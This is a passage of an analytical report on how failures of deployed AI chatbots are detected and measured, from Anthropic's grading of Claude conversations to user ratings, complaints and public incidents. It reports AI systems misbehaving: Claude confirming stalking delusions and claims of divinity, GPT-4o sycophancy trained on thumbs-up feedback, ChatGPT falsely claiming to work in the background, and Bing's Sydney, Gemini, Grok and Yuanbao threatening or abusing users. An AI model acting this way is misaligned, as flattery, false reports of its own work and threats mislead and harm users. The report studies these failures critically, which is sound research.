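2. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also graded four "amplifying factors": treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Where the potential for distortion was at least moderate, it looked for signs of actual harm.
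3. Opus wrote short summaries of what Claude and the user had done.
4. Clio's methods grouped the summaries and described each group.

These are the approximate results per 100,000 conversations, worked out from the rates that Sharma and colleagues and Anthropic published:

| What the conversation might distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actual harm detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
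| Beliefs | 1,700 | 410 | 76 | 48 |
| Value judgments | 1,400 | 480 | 48 | None |
| Actions | 2,100 | 890 | 17 | 18 |

Anthropic describes severe disempowerment as a state in which the user's independent judgment is "fundamentally compromised", but the instructions to the grader set a lower bar. A single reply that confirms an extremely implausible belief can count as severe if the stakes are high enough.

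To check the grader, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, for 350 labels in total. Opus's grades matched these labels exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is respectable agreement on a subjective question, but one-level errors matter a great deal when severe cases are rare. On the beliefs scale, Opus graded about 6,100 conversations as moderate and 1,140 as severe. If about 600 of the severe grades should have been moderate, more than half of the severe grades would be wrong, even though the errors would equal only a tenth of the number graded moderate. The 50 test conversations can't rule this out, because they came from chats that users had rated, and the researchers deliberately included extra severe ones.

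Opus made such mistakes when it checked for authority. It was meant to flag conversations in which users placed Claude above themselves, for example by calling it "Master", but the second most common pattern in the flagged conversations was users requiring Claude to call *them* "Master".

The first stage causes a smaller error in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku filtered out about 12 per cent of those that Opus would have graded as moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. Including them would raise the rates by roughly an eighth.

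### Where the cases are concentrated

The rate of severe cases involving beliefs, 0.076 per cent, is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases if its rate matched Claude's.

The average mixes together very different uses. About 40 per cent of the conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe potential of any kind was close to zero. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8 per cent, and in healthcare and in society and culture it was about 5 per cent. (Anthropic's description of its own version of the chart gives a higher figure for relationships, about 9.5 per cent.)

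Suppose 40,000 conversations are about software and 5,000 are about relationships. If 0.1 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second have at least moderate potential to weaken the user's judgment, that makes 40 conversations about software and 400 about relationships. The combined rate is about 1 per cent, which is ten times the rate for software and an eighth of the rate for relationships. A company could halve its combined rate by attracting more programmers, without changing how its model answers questions about relationships.

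Actual harm is concentrated in the same way. Opus found signs of it in about 0.57 per cent of conversations about relationships and 0.65 per cent of those about society and culture, around ten times the rate for all conversations. The potential for distortion also rose steadily with the user's vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

### Agreement that the user asks for

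In the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common cause was Claude endorsing what the user already suspected. The next most common was false precision, such as a confident prediction about something nobody could know. Claude rarely made facts up outright. The beliefs at risk were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling.

These conversations tended to escalate. In one group, users started out suspecting that someone was watching them and asked whether they were crazy. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised stalking, and the users built larger theories on each confirmation. In another group, Claude affirmed users' belief that they were prophets or divine beings.

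In conversations about value judgments, users nearly always asked for a verdict, typically on the character of a partner or relative, and Claude gave one. When users asked about actions, Claude most often wrote the whole script. Some users had it write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. They sent the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one.

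Claude may have acted against these users even though it mostly gave them the agreement they were looking for. Someone who asks "am I crazy?" presumably wants a true answer, and a false confirmation fails them even if they welcome it. The conversations about beliefs therefore count against the modest claim that models don't mistreat the people they work for. A user who asks for help with a love letter and gets one has much less reason to complain.

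These conversations offer little evidence that Claude has an agenda of its own. A model with an agenda would probably push different users in the same direction, whatever their initial beliefs, but Claude seems to have supported persecution theories with one user and claims of divinity with another. However, the graders did not check whether Claude pushed users in a consistent direction, and some of its verdicts on relationships did favour leaving or blocking a partner. Many of these users had asked whether their partner was manipulating them, so Claude may have been agreeing with the user in these cases too.

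The ratings for value judgments and actions are also weaker evidence about Claude's conduct, because the grading rules depend heavily on what the user does. In one example given to the grader, rated severe, a user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person, and the example doesn't include what the model answered. In another, rated moderate, a user has the model answer a work email, sends the reply unchanged, and asks for help with a second one. The moderate rate for actions, the highest in its column, therefore includes some ordinary help with writing, and so do the rates for each subject.

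### Whether detected harm is a lower bound

Sharma and colleagues argue that their figures for actual harm, 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions, are probably lower bounds. Users who regret sending a message may never return to tell Claude, and those who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss regret expressed in a later one. The grader was told to choose "unknown" when in doubt.

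These are good reasons to think the study missed many cases. But its figures are a lower bound only if most of the cases it found are real, and the evidence for that is weak. The researchers adjusted the grader's instructions until its answers matched their own on a handful of genuine examples. They argue that if the grader were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many obvious ones while searching for those examples. They don't report how many of its flags they checked or how many were wrong.

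Fairly small grading error rates would change these figures substantially. The belief figure comes from about 720 conversations, a tenth of the 7,200 with at least moderate potential. If the grader wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless ones, only about 380 of the 720 would be real, and the rate would fall from 0.048 to 0.025 per cent. The action figure comes from about 270 conversations out of 13,172, and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would account for nearly all of them.

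One result suggests that the grader may raise false alarms. The researchers could not find any genuine examples of actual harm to value judgments in the conversations users had rated. Yet they also report user ratings for conversations with such harm, so the grader must have flagged some. Either they found genuine examples later or the grader was wrong.

Some errors would be hard for any grader to avoid. The rules require that the user's new belief be false, but a grader can't tell from a transcript whether an ex-partner is following someone. The rules also count people who arrived with delusions and left more convinced. Claude failed these people, but they might have grown more convinced anyway. People also regret messages they wrote alone or with a friend's help.

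Claude probably misled people in more conversations than were detected, because there are many ways to miss one. But the figures don't set a minimum for how much harm Claude caused. Anthropic could test the grader more thoroughly without intruding on anyone's privacy, because users who rate a conversation agree to share its full text. Staff could read a few hundred of the rated conversations that the grader flagged and publish the share it flagged correctly.

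### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated. They analysed 563,612 from October 2024 to November 2025, including about 43,000 from each full month. Moderate and severe potential for weakening users' judgment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual belief distortion reached about 1 per cent of rated conversations in August and then partly declined. People choose which conversations to rate, so these levels don't apply to ordinary traffic.

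The researchers do not claim to know the cause, but their data make some explanations less likely. People rated more conversations about personal subjects as the year went on, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

Improvements in Claude's capabilities can explain only a little of the increase. A more capable Claude would have drawn fewer complaints about basic failures, so personal conversations would have made up more of what remained. The share of ratings that were positive did rise, from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.6 per cent in November 2025. But if vanished complaints explain that whole change, they amounted to only about 9 per cent of the original sample, and losing them would have raised the share of everything else by about a tenth. Most of the improvement in ratings also came before June 2025, too early to account for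 much of the increase.

New models may have contributed, since the rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued gradually over several months, and a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. Among the amplifying factors, vulnerability increased the most, which is consistent with people confiding in Claude more or with more vulnerable people starting to rate it. A new model could contribute to both changes, so the explanations are hard to separate.

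### What users and preference models reward

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion more often than the average for the whole period, 79.8 per cent. This comparison may exaggerate users' enthusiasm, because these conversations were more common in later months, when users rated everything more highly. Timing alone could produce a gap of up to about four percentage points.

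Ratings were below average when users showed signs of actual harm to their value judgments or actions, as expected from people expressing regret. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. User ratings are therefore least useful for detecting deception when it has succeeded.

This could affect how models behave, because companies use ratings and similar judgments to train preference models, which score replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to lead Claude to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The larger N is, the more the preference model influences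 which replies are chosen.

Choosing replies with the preference model barely changed how often they were disempowering.

The examples suggest that the test partly measured tone. In one, a user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. is struggling with a report and asks Claude to decide what to do next. Both replies tell the user to eat and then return to the report. The grader marked the first, which gives firm instructions, as disempowering and approved of the second, which adds that the user knows their own situation best. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. Many tired and hungry people would also prefer the firmer reply, and it is hard to see how it would harm them.

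### Compared with whom?

It is hard to tell whether one severe case in 1,300 conversations is a lot without knowing how often human advisers do similar harm. Friends also take sides in break-ups, call someone's ex a narcissist and help write messages that the sender later regrets. If they do so more often than Claude, people who turn to Claude may end up with better judgment than those who ask friends.

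The study also counts only losses. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), which draws on interviews and observation, indicates that daily chatbot users often feel more able to act in the world as a result. Feeling more able doesn't prove that they are, since the Claude users who adopted false beliefs were pleased too. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies 72 per cent of about 250,000 conversations as led by the human with the AI assisting, though a user who directs every step of a conversation can still come away with a false belief.

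*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) directly compared models' responses with human judgments, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Models often endorsed the behaviour of posters whom the readers had condemned. However, Reddit users tend to be argumentative, and might have judged the posters more harshly than friends would.

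*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison between AI and human advisers. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. ChatGPT affirmed what the person was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. Participants also found ChatGPT more trustworthy and convincing.

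The agreement had no clear effect on how much people gave. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it advised participants, the amount it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model did not press any preference shown in its direct answers on the people it advised. This is modest evidence against a hidden agenda, and it fits the Claude conversations, where the model mostly followed the user.

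The experiment can't show whether Claude's rate of severe cases is high or low. The human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525, and a four-minute chat about a donation leaves little time for a delusion to develop. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same grading rules to long conversations in which people talk to friends or therapists about their marriages, illnesses and suspicions.

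## What ratings, repeated requests and complaints reveal

Graders judge failures from a transcript, but users often know things it leaves out, such as whether the code ran or the promised file arrived. Users may respond to a failure by clicking thumbs-down, asking again, getting angry, giving up or writing to a regulator. Nearly all of these reactions depend on the user noticing a problem, so they reveal annoying failures better than well-hidden ones.

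### Ratings and regenerated replies

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records one person's opinion of one reply, and most people never leave one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how developers at Google used a coding assistant over nine weeks. The 372 developers in its sample rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 replies, or 0.6 per cent. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public website where a model reviews research papers voted on 2.5 per cent of the model's comments.

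The replies that people rate may also be unusual. Sharma and colleagues warn that Claude's users may mostly rate replies that are notably good or notably bad. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) expresses the problem in two equations. Let q be the share of replies that are good and r the chance that a user rates a good reply, and suppose users are k times as likely to rate a bad one. If u and d are the shares of all replies that get a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, then

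u = q × r

d / u = k × (1 − q) / q

A company knows what share of replies get a thumbs-up and what share get a thumbs-down. It can't work out from these what share of replies are good, because it doesn't know how likely users are to rate a good reply or a bad one. Suppose 5 per cent of replies get a thumbs-up and 10 per cent a thumbs-down, and users give thumbs-up only to good replies and thumbs-down only to bad ones. If users are about 0.9 times as likely to rate a bad reply as a good one, 30 per cent of the replies are good. If they are 4.7 times as likely, 70 per cent are good.

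The equations also assume that users can tell good replies from bad ones, and collecting more ratings would not help when they can't. Someone who believes a model's false claim that it finished a task may well give the reply a thumbs-up, just as Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

A click on the regenerate button, which requests another answer to the same message, is even harder to interpret. The user may have spotted an error, met a refusal or simply wanted a different joke. Nam and colleagues suggest that frequent regeneration could mean users are struggling, but they did not test this.

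Clicks can be misleading evidence even when a button is clearly labelled. The paper-review site has a "resolve" button for marking a comment as dealt with. Users clicked it on 24 per cent of the comments they had voted up and 41 per cent of those they had voted down, so some were probably using it to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

### Dissatisfaction in the next message

Users who ignore the rating buttons may still show what they thought of a reply in their next message. They may rephrase the request, say the answer is wrong, explain how to correct it or ask for something that was missing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats all four as negative feedback. Such feedback comes only from people who still want an answer and think they might get one.

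Estimates of how often users express satisfaction or dissatisfaction vary widely, even for the same public dataset. In *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues had a model classify users' next messages in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, and it labelled 17 per cent negative, 1 per cent positive and 82 per cent neutral. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8 per cent of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations. But Liu and colleagues labelled by hand 109 conversations from WildChat and a similar dataset, LMSYS, and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative.

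Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first plot did not fully satisfy the user. A stricter grader would call it a new request.

Graders also miss a lot. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label conversations they had already labelled by hand, it had a precision of 61 per cent and a recall of 36 per cent. *WildFeedback* reports that GPT-4 agreed with people less about dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50) than about satisfaction (0.69). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

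Most of this dissatisfaction must concern ordinary mistakes and misunderstandings. The 17 per cent rate is many times the figure of about 1 per cent that OpenAI found for misaligned actions, though WildChat's conversations come from older models. Refusals don't explain it either. In samples that Liu and colleagues examined, refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere.

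Praise can be misleading too. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for answering something it should have refused. Users also sometimes complain about correct refusals. Peng and colleagues found about 572 such complaints while building a training set of 186,000 examples, and corrected the labels. They trained a preference model with and without the corrections. On a test in which refusing was the right answer, its accuracy was 90.4 per cent with them and 28.5 per cent without. The unjustified complaints were a tiny share of the training data, but they were enough to make the model rate refusals poorly.

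### Frustration and abandoned chats

Nam and colleagues also used a language model to rate the emotion in every developer message after the first in each conversation, from extremely negative to extremely positive. They treated each rating as feedback on the previous reply. About 7 per cent of all messages were negative and 1 per cent positive, which gave them 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 85 per cent of the negative labels. But the researchers point out that a developer can be frustrated by a correct reply they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

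In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, by contrast, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Google's developers sent about seven negative messages for every positive one, and in WildChat the ratio was 17 to 1. People may be harder to please when fixing code, but OpenAI's classifier was probably also counting something different. OpenAI did not publish the classifier's prompt, and Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that human raters barely agreed about the quality of an interaction, with a kappa of 0.13. These ratios are weak evidence of how often a model misleads people.

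Abandoned chats are the most ambiguous signal. About a third of the conversations that Nam and colleagues studied contained a single request, and we can't tell from a log whether the developer got what they needed or gave up. Frustrated people don't always leave quickly, either. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones, although a longer conversation also has more chances to go wrong.

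Whether people stop using a product is a slightly clearer signal. Developers whose messages were more negative over four weeks were less likely to return in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in who came back. Return rates also miss people harmed by continued use, such as the Claude users who kept returning to have it write all their romantic messages.

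### Searching for conversations that go sour

OpenAI has used users' frustration to find failures, which is easier than counting them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The models assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause the change, quoted their evidence and grouped similar cases. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

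In one example, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours, increasingly frustrated, before ChatGPT admitted that it could not do the work. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request was unclear about whether to remove some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran it, then reported that it had deleted all their data.

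Users' reactions are worth searching because they can reveal problems that a grader would otherwise miss. In the macro example, a grader reading only the request and the code would have struggled to see that anything was wrong, because the evidence was in the user's spreadsheet. The user described the problem in the next message. Similarly, a grader that can't open a file can still learn from the user that it is blank.

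Of these two examples, only the promised background work is clearly deception. The macro was a careless guess. Elsewhere, ChatGPT insisted on the wrong details of an earthquake the user had just felt, and ended eight replies in a row with the same unnecessary offer. It also helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The user had requested this harmful help, and the search found the conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would reply.

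The doubling is hard to interpret because Sheahan does not give the two rates. Part of the increase may also come from the method, since angry users often say what went wrong, which makes it easier for the grader to spot.

Even if the doubling is real, most violations probably occur in conversations where nobody seems upset. If mood worsens in 10 per cent of conversations, and violations are twice as common there as in the rest, the share of all violations that the search could find is

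(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 18%

The search did find some faults that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations where their mood had worsened anyway.

Sheahan tested the graders on a set of conversations with extra examples of bad behaviour. Newer models did better than older ones, but this doesn't establish the graders' precision on ordinary traffic. In another check, the graders compared OpenAI's models using only their conversations, and flagged fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o but more problems with tone. This matched public complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. It also means a search based on users' moods can pick up a cold manner as well as a lie.

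### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in trials, then withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not separate the effects of the different changes.

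Before the release, the results of OpenAI's usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version on the strength of the users' response despite the testers' concerns, and later described that decision as the wrong call.

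Users' approval therefore influenced the decision twice, in training the model and then in testing it. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained that the model had become obsequious. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

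Users complained about the model after its release, although other users had rated it well in the trial. One likely reason is that a compliment can seem deserved on its own but looks absurd when the model gives it to everyone. People in the trial saw only their own conversations, but after the release users could compare replies online.

The episode gives some support to the idea that wide use exposes bad behaviour, at least when it is blatant, sudden and common. A change that crept in over several months would be harder to notice, because users would have no recent version to compare it with. Training rewarded approval, so the model became better at getting it, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had an agenda.

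OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change should help at least with advice that a user later regrets.

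### Complaints to regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in one year, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. A chronically ill user in Pennsylvania who had spent hours writing with ChatGPT complained that it said it had alerted human support, was contacting them every hour and had saved all the work. The user later got back mostly blank documents and fragments. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication.

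Many complaints have little to do with a model's conduct. Some of the 93 concerned subscriptions that were hard to cancel or fake ChatGPT websites. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints concerning OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, including several from people who had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services. Two Claude subscribers were angry about usage limits. In FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), which contains the complaints themselves, people also accuse OpenAI of keeping data it claimed to have deleted. Neither outlet could verify the allegations.

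One person complained to the FTC that losing GPT-4o had left them shaking and unable to eat. OpenAI had removed the model when it introduced GPT-5, having already undone the model's April update. If OpenAI tried only to minimise complaints, it would have some reason to keep a model that other people say harmed them.

Several complaints rely on confessions by the chatbot. One person said ChatGPT had admitted being programmed to deceive users, and the Pennsylvania user said it had admitted putting the brand ahead of customers' well-being. These admissions are very weak evidence of a hidden agenda, because a model that readily agrees with its users may also agree when they accuse it of something.

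ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo published its article, so there was roughly one complaint for every 7.5 million of them. This is not a failure rate, because people complained only if they noticed a problem, blamed ChatGPT for it, knew that the FTC accepts complaints and took the trouble to write one. The FTC is also an American agency, while ChatGPT has users all over the world. Nobody knows what share of harmed users complained, so even if all 93 complaints were valid, they could represent 9,300 harmed users (if one in 100 complained) or 9.3 million (if one in 100,000 did).

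OpenAI's measurements suggest that very few people complain. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users got just one reply a week from GPT-5.4, about 100,000 people a week would receive a false claim that the model was working in the background.

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also ask people who would never file a complaint. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites an American survey in which 10 per cent of users said following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them. That is about 750,000 times the complaint rate. The survey doesn't show that ChatGPT deceived these people, since honest errors can also cause harm and respondents may have been wrong about the cause.

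Complaint counts can't show which products are more dangerous. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports that people submitted about themselves or others. Of these, 126 named ChatGPT and 15 named Character.AI, but the difference may just reflect ChatGPT's popularity and who heard about the survey.

Complaints are more useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody was tracking. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) found Reddit users who said that ChatGPT blamed them for its own limitations. This fault has no category of its own among OpenAI's eight misaligned actions. Finding such cases takes a lot of sorting. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) drew on 18 months of Reddit posts about harm from AI, and notes that many posts in one of its categories were routine complaints about usability.

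The FTC uses complaints in a similar way, to spot trends and decide what to investigate. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), but it did not say whether consumer complaints had contributed to that decision. In October it ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about recent safety incidents. It also wants documents on their safeguards and some of their marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

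Eight states sued OpenAI separately the same month. They allege that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They also accuse ChatGPT of coaching people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). OpenAI says it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving its safeguards. The courts have not yet tested the states' claims. If the lawsuits or the FTC's demands force OpenAI to disclose how many conversations it checked and how many went wrong, the public will be able to calculate failure rates, which can't be calculated from complaints alone.

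## Hostile, threatening and manipulative replies

Public reports should reveal hostile replies better than most other failures, because users notice an insult or a threat and can quickly post a screenshot of it, whereas they often miss a well-hidden lie. Apart from the lawsuits over self-harm, the clearest cases are those in which a user published the reply and the company acknowledged a problem. To learn much from these cases, we need to know what the user had said beforehand and why the model replied as it did.

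### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot version of its search engine, Bing, to selected testers. According to Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023), the chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released publicly and Microsoft had spent months customising. Testers soon published conversations in which the chatbot, sometimes calling itself Sydney, became abusive or clingy.

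In the most famous conversation, which lasted two hours, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose asked Bing's chatbot about its "shadow self", a Jungian term for the hidden side of a personality. It wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and said it wanted to break its rules and become human. Roose had invited these dark fantasies, but in his account, The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), he says the chatbot then declared out of nowhere that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Love at First Click* (2023), he says he told it he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but it kept returning to love for much of the next hour.

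Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, but only after he asked whether Microsoft should shut it down because of its mistakes, according to WFAE (2023). It called him ugly, short and unathletic, and Fortune (2023) reports that it compared him to Hitler and Pol Pot. It also threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar, beginning with "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", according to *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article Sydney Microsoft Prometheus*, an overview of the episode.

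In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft blamed the hostile replies on long conversations and users' own prompting. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most people would never see such replies, because they took a lot of prompting to produce.

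In a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced limits of 5 turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. It said only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. If users wrote half the messages in those conversations, about one conversation in 100 had at least 25 user messages, well past the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble.

Long context explains Roose's case better than tone does, since he was trying to change the subject. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which by then contained many of the chatbot's own messages about secret desires. But Microsoft did not publish a test of this explanation, and its customised version of GPT-4 may have been unusually prone to such replies. The limit on turns doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it would suppress any behaviour that takes many turns to appear,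 whatever the cause.

In its conversation with Roose, Sydney does look as if it was pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. However, the apparent goal changed between users, and the chatbot had little power to act on its threats. Microsoft's first post lists sending email among the features that testers were requesting, which suggests that the chatbot could not yet do so. The episode is strong evidence that a released model could mistreat its users, but much weaker evidence of an agenda that lasted beyond one conversation.

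### Gemini and Grok

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. Gemini told him he was "a waste of time and resources" and a burden on society, and ended with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* gives the full reply, describes a back-and-forth about the homework topic, and mentions no provocation.

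Google called the reply "non-sensical" and said it had acted to prevent similar ones, according to Audacy's *Google's chatbot tells student 'you are not special, you should die'*. But the reply was coherent and abusive. Its language about burdens on society was somewhat related to the homework topic, which may have influenced the wording. Google did not identify a cause in its statement, so we can't tell whether the problem came from training, the length of the conversation or something else. This is a clearer case of unprovoked hostility than Sydney's, but we can infer very little from one outburst about whether the model had a lasting aim.

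In July 2025, Grok, an xAI chatbot that replies to users on the social network X, publicly posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an update had accidentally restored some old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, these instructions led Grok to copy the tone and context of other people's posts, even extremist ones.

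xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). But Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). Three days later, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix its behaviour by changing its standing instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*).

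The old instructions probably triggered the abuse, possibly because training had left the model too likely to write it. xAI temporarily switched the bot off on X, so the end of the abuse doesn't show that the instructions were the only problem. The case also differs from the other two because much of the abuse targeted Jews in general rather than the person talking to Grok. When users had goaded Grok into writing abuse, they got the harmful content they wanted.

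### Yuanbao's insults in 2026

In January 2026, a user of Yuanbao, a popular chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, asked for help improving some website code. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) reports that the chatbot replied, "Why are you so annoying?" According to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), it also told the user to get lost and called one request dumb. The user denied writing anything prohibited or sensitive, and provided screen recordings showing the chatbot abusing them twice within two hours (Zhitongcaijing, 2026).

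Tencent called the replies a rare malfunction unrelated to the user's actions or to human staff, according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026). Provocation is an unlikely explanation, because Tencent had an incentive to blame the user if the conversation supported that. But calling the replies a malfunction doesn't explain why the model became abusive.

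Within weeks of that case, a man in Xi'an asked Tencent's AI tool Yuanbao for a New Year picture and requested several changes. Yuanbao replaced the greeting in the picture with an obscenity about his mother. Tencent blamed abnormal output over multiple turns, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

In both cases, the user was asking the model to modify something. The model may have learned from human writing how people respond to repeated demands for revisions, and then imitated an irritated person. Tencent has not confirmed this, and the two failures may have different causes.

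### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The hostile replies embarrassed Microsoft, Google, xAI and Tencent. Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, can make money from manipulative replies that keep people using them longer, because many sell subscriptions or advertising.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four pairs of messages, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and checked by hand whether each was emotionally manipulative. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", although the users were simulated.

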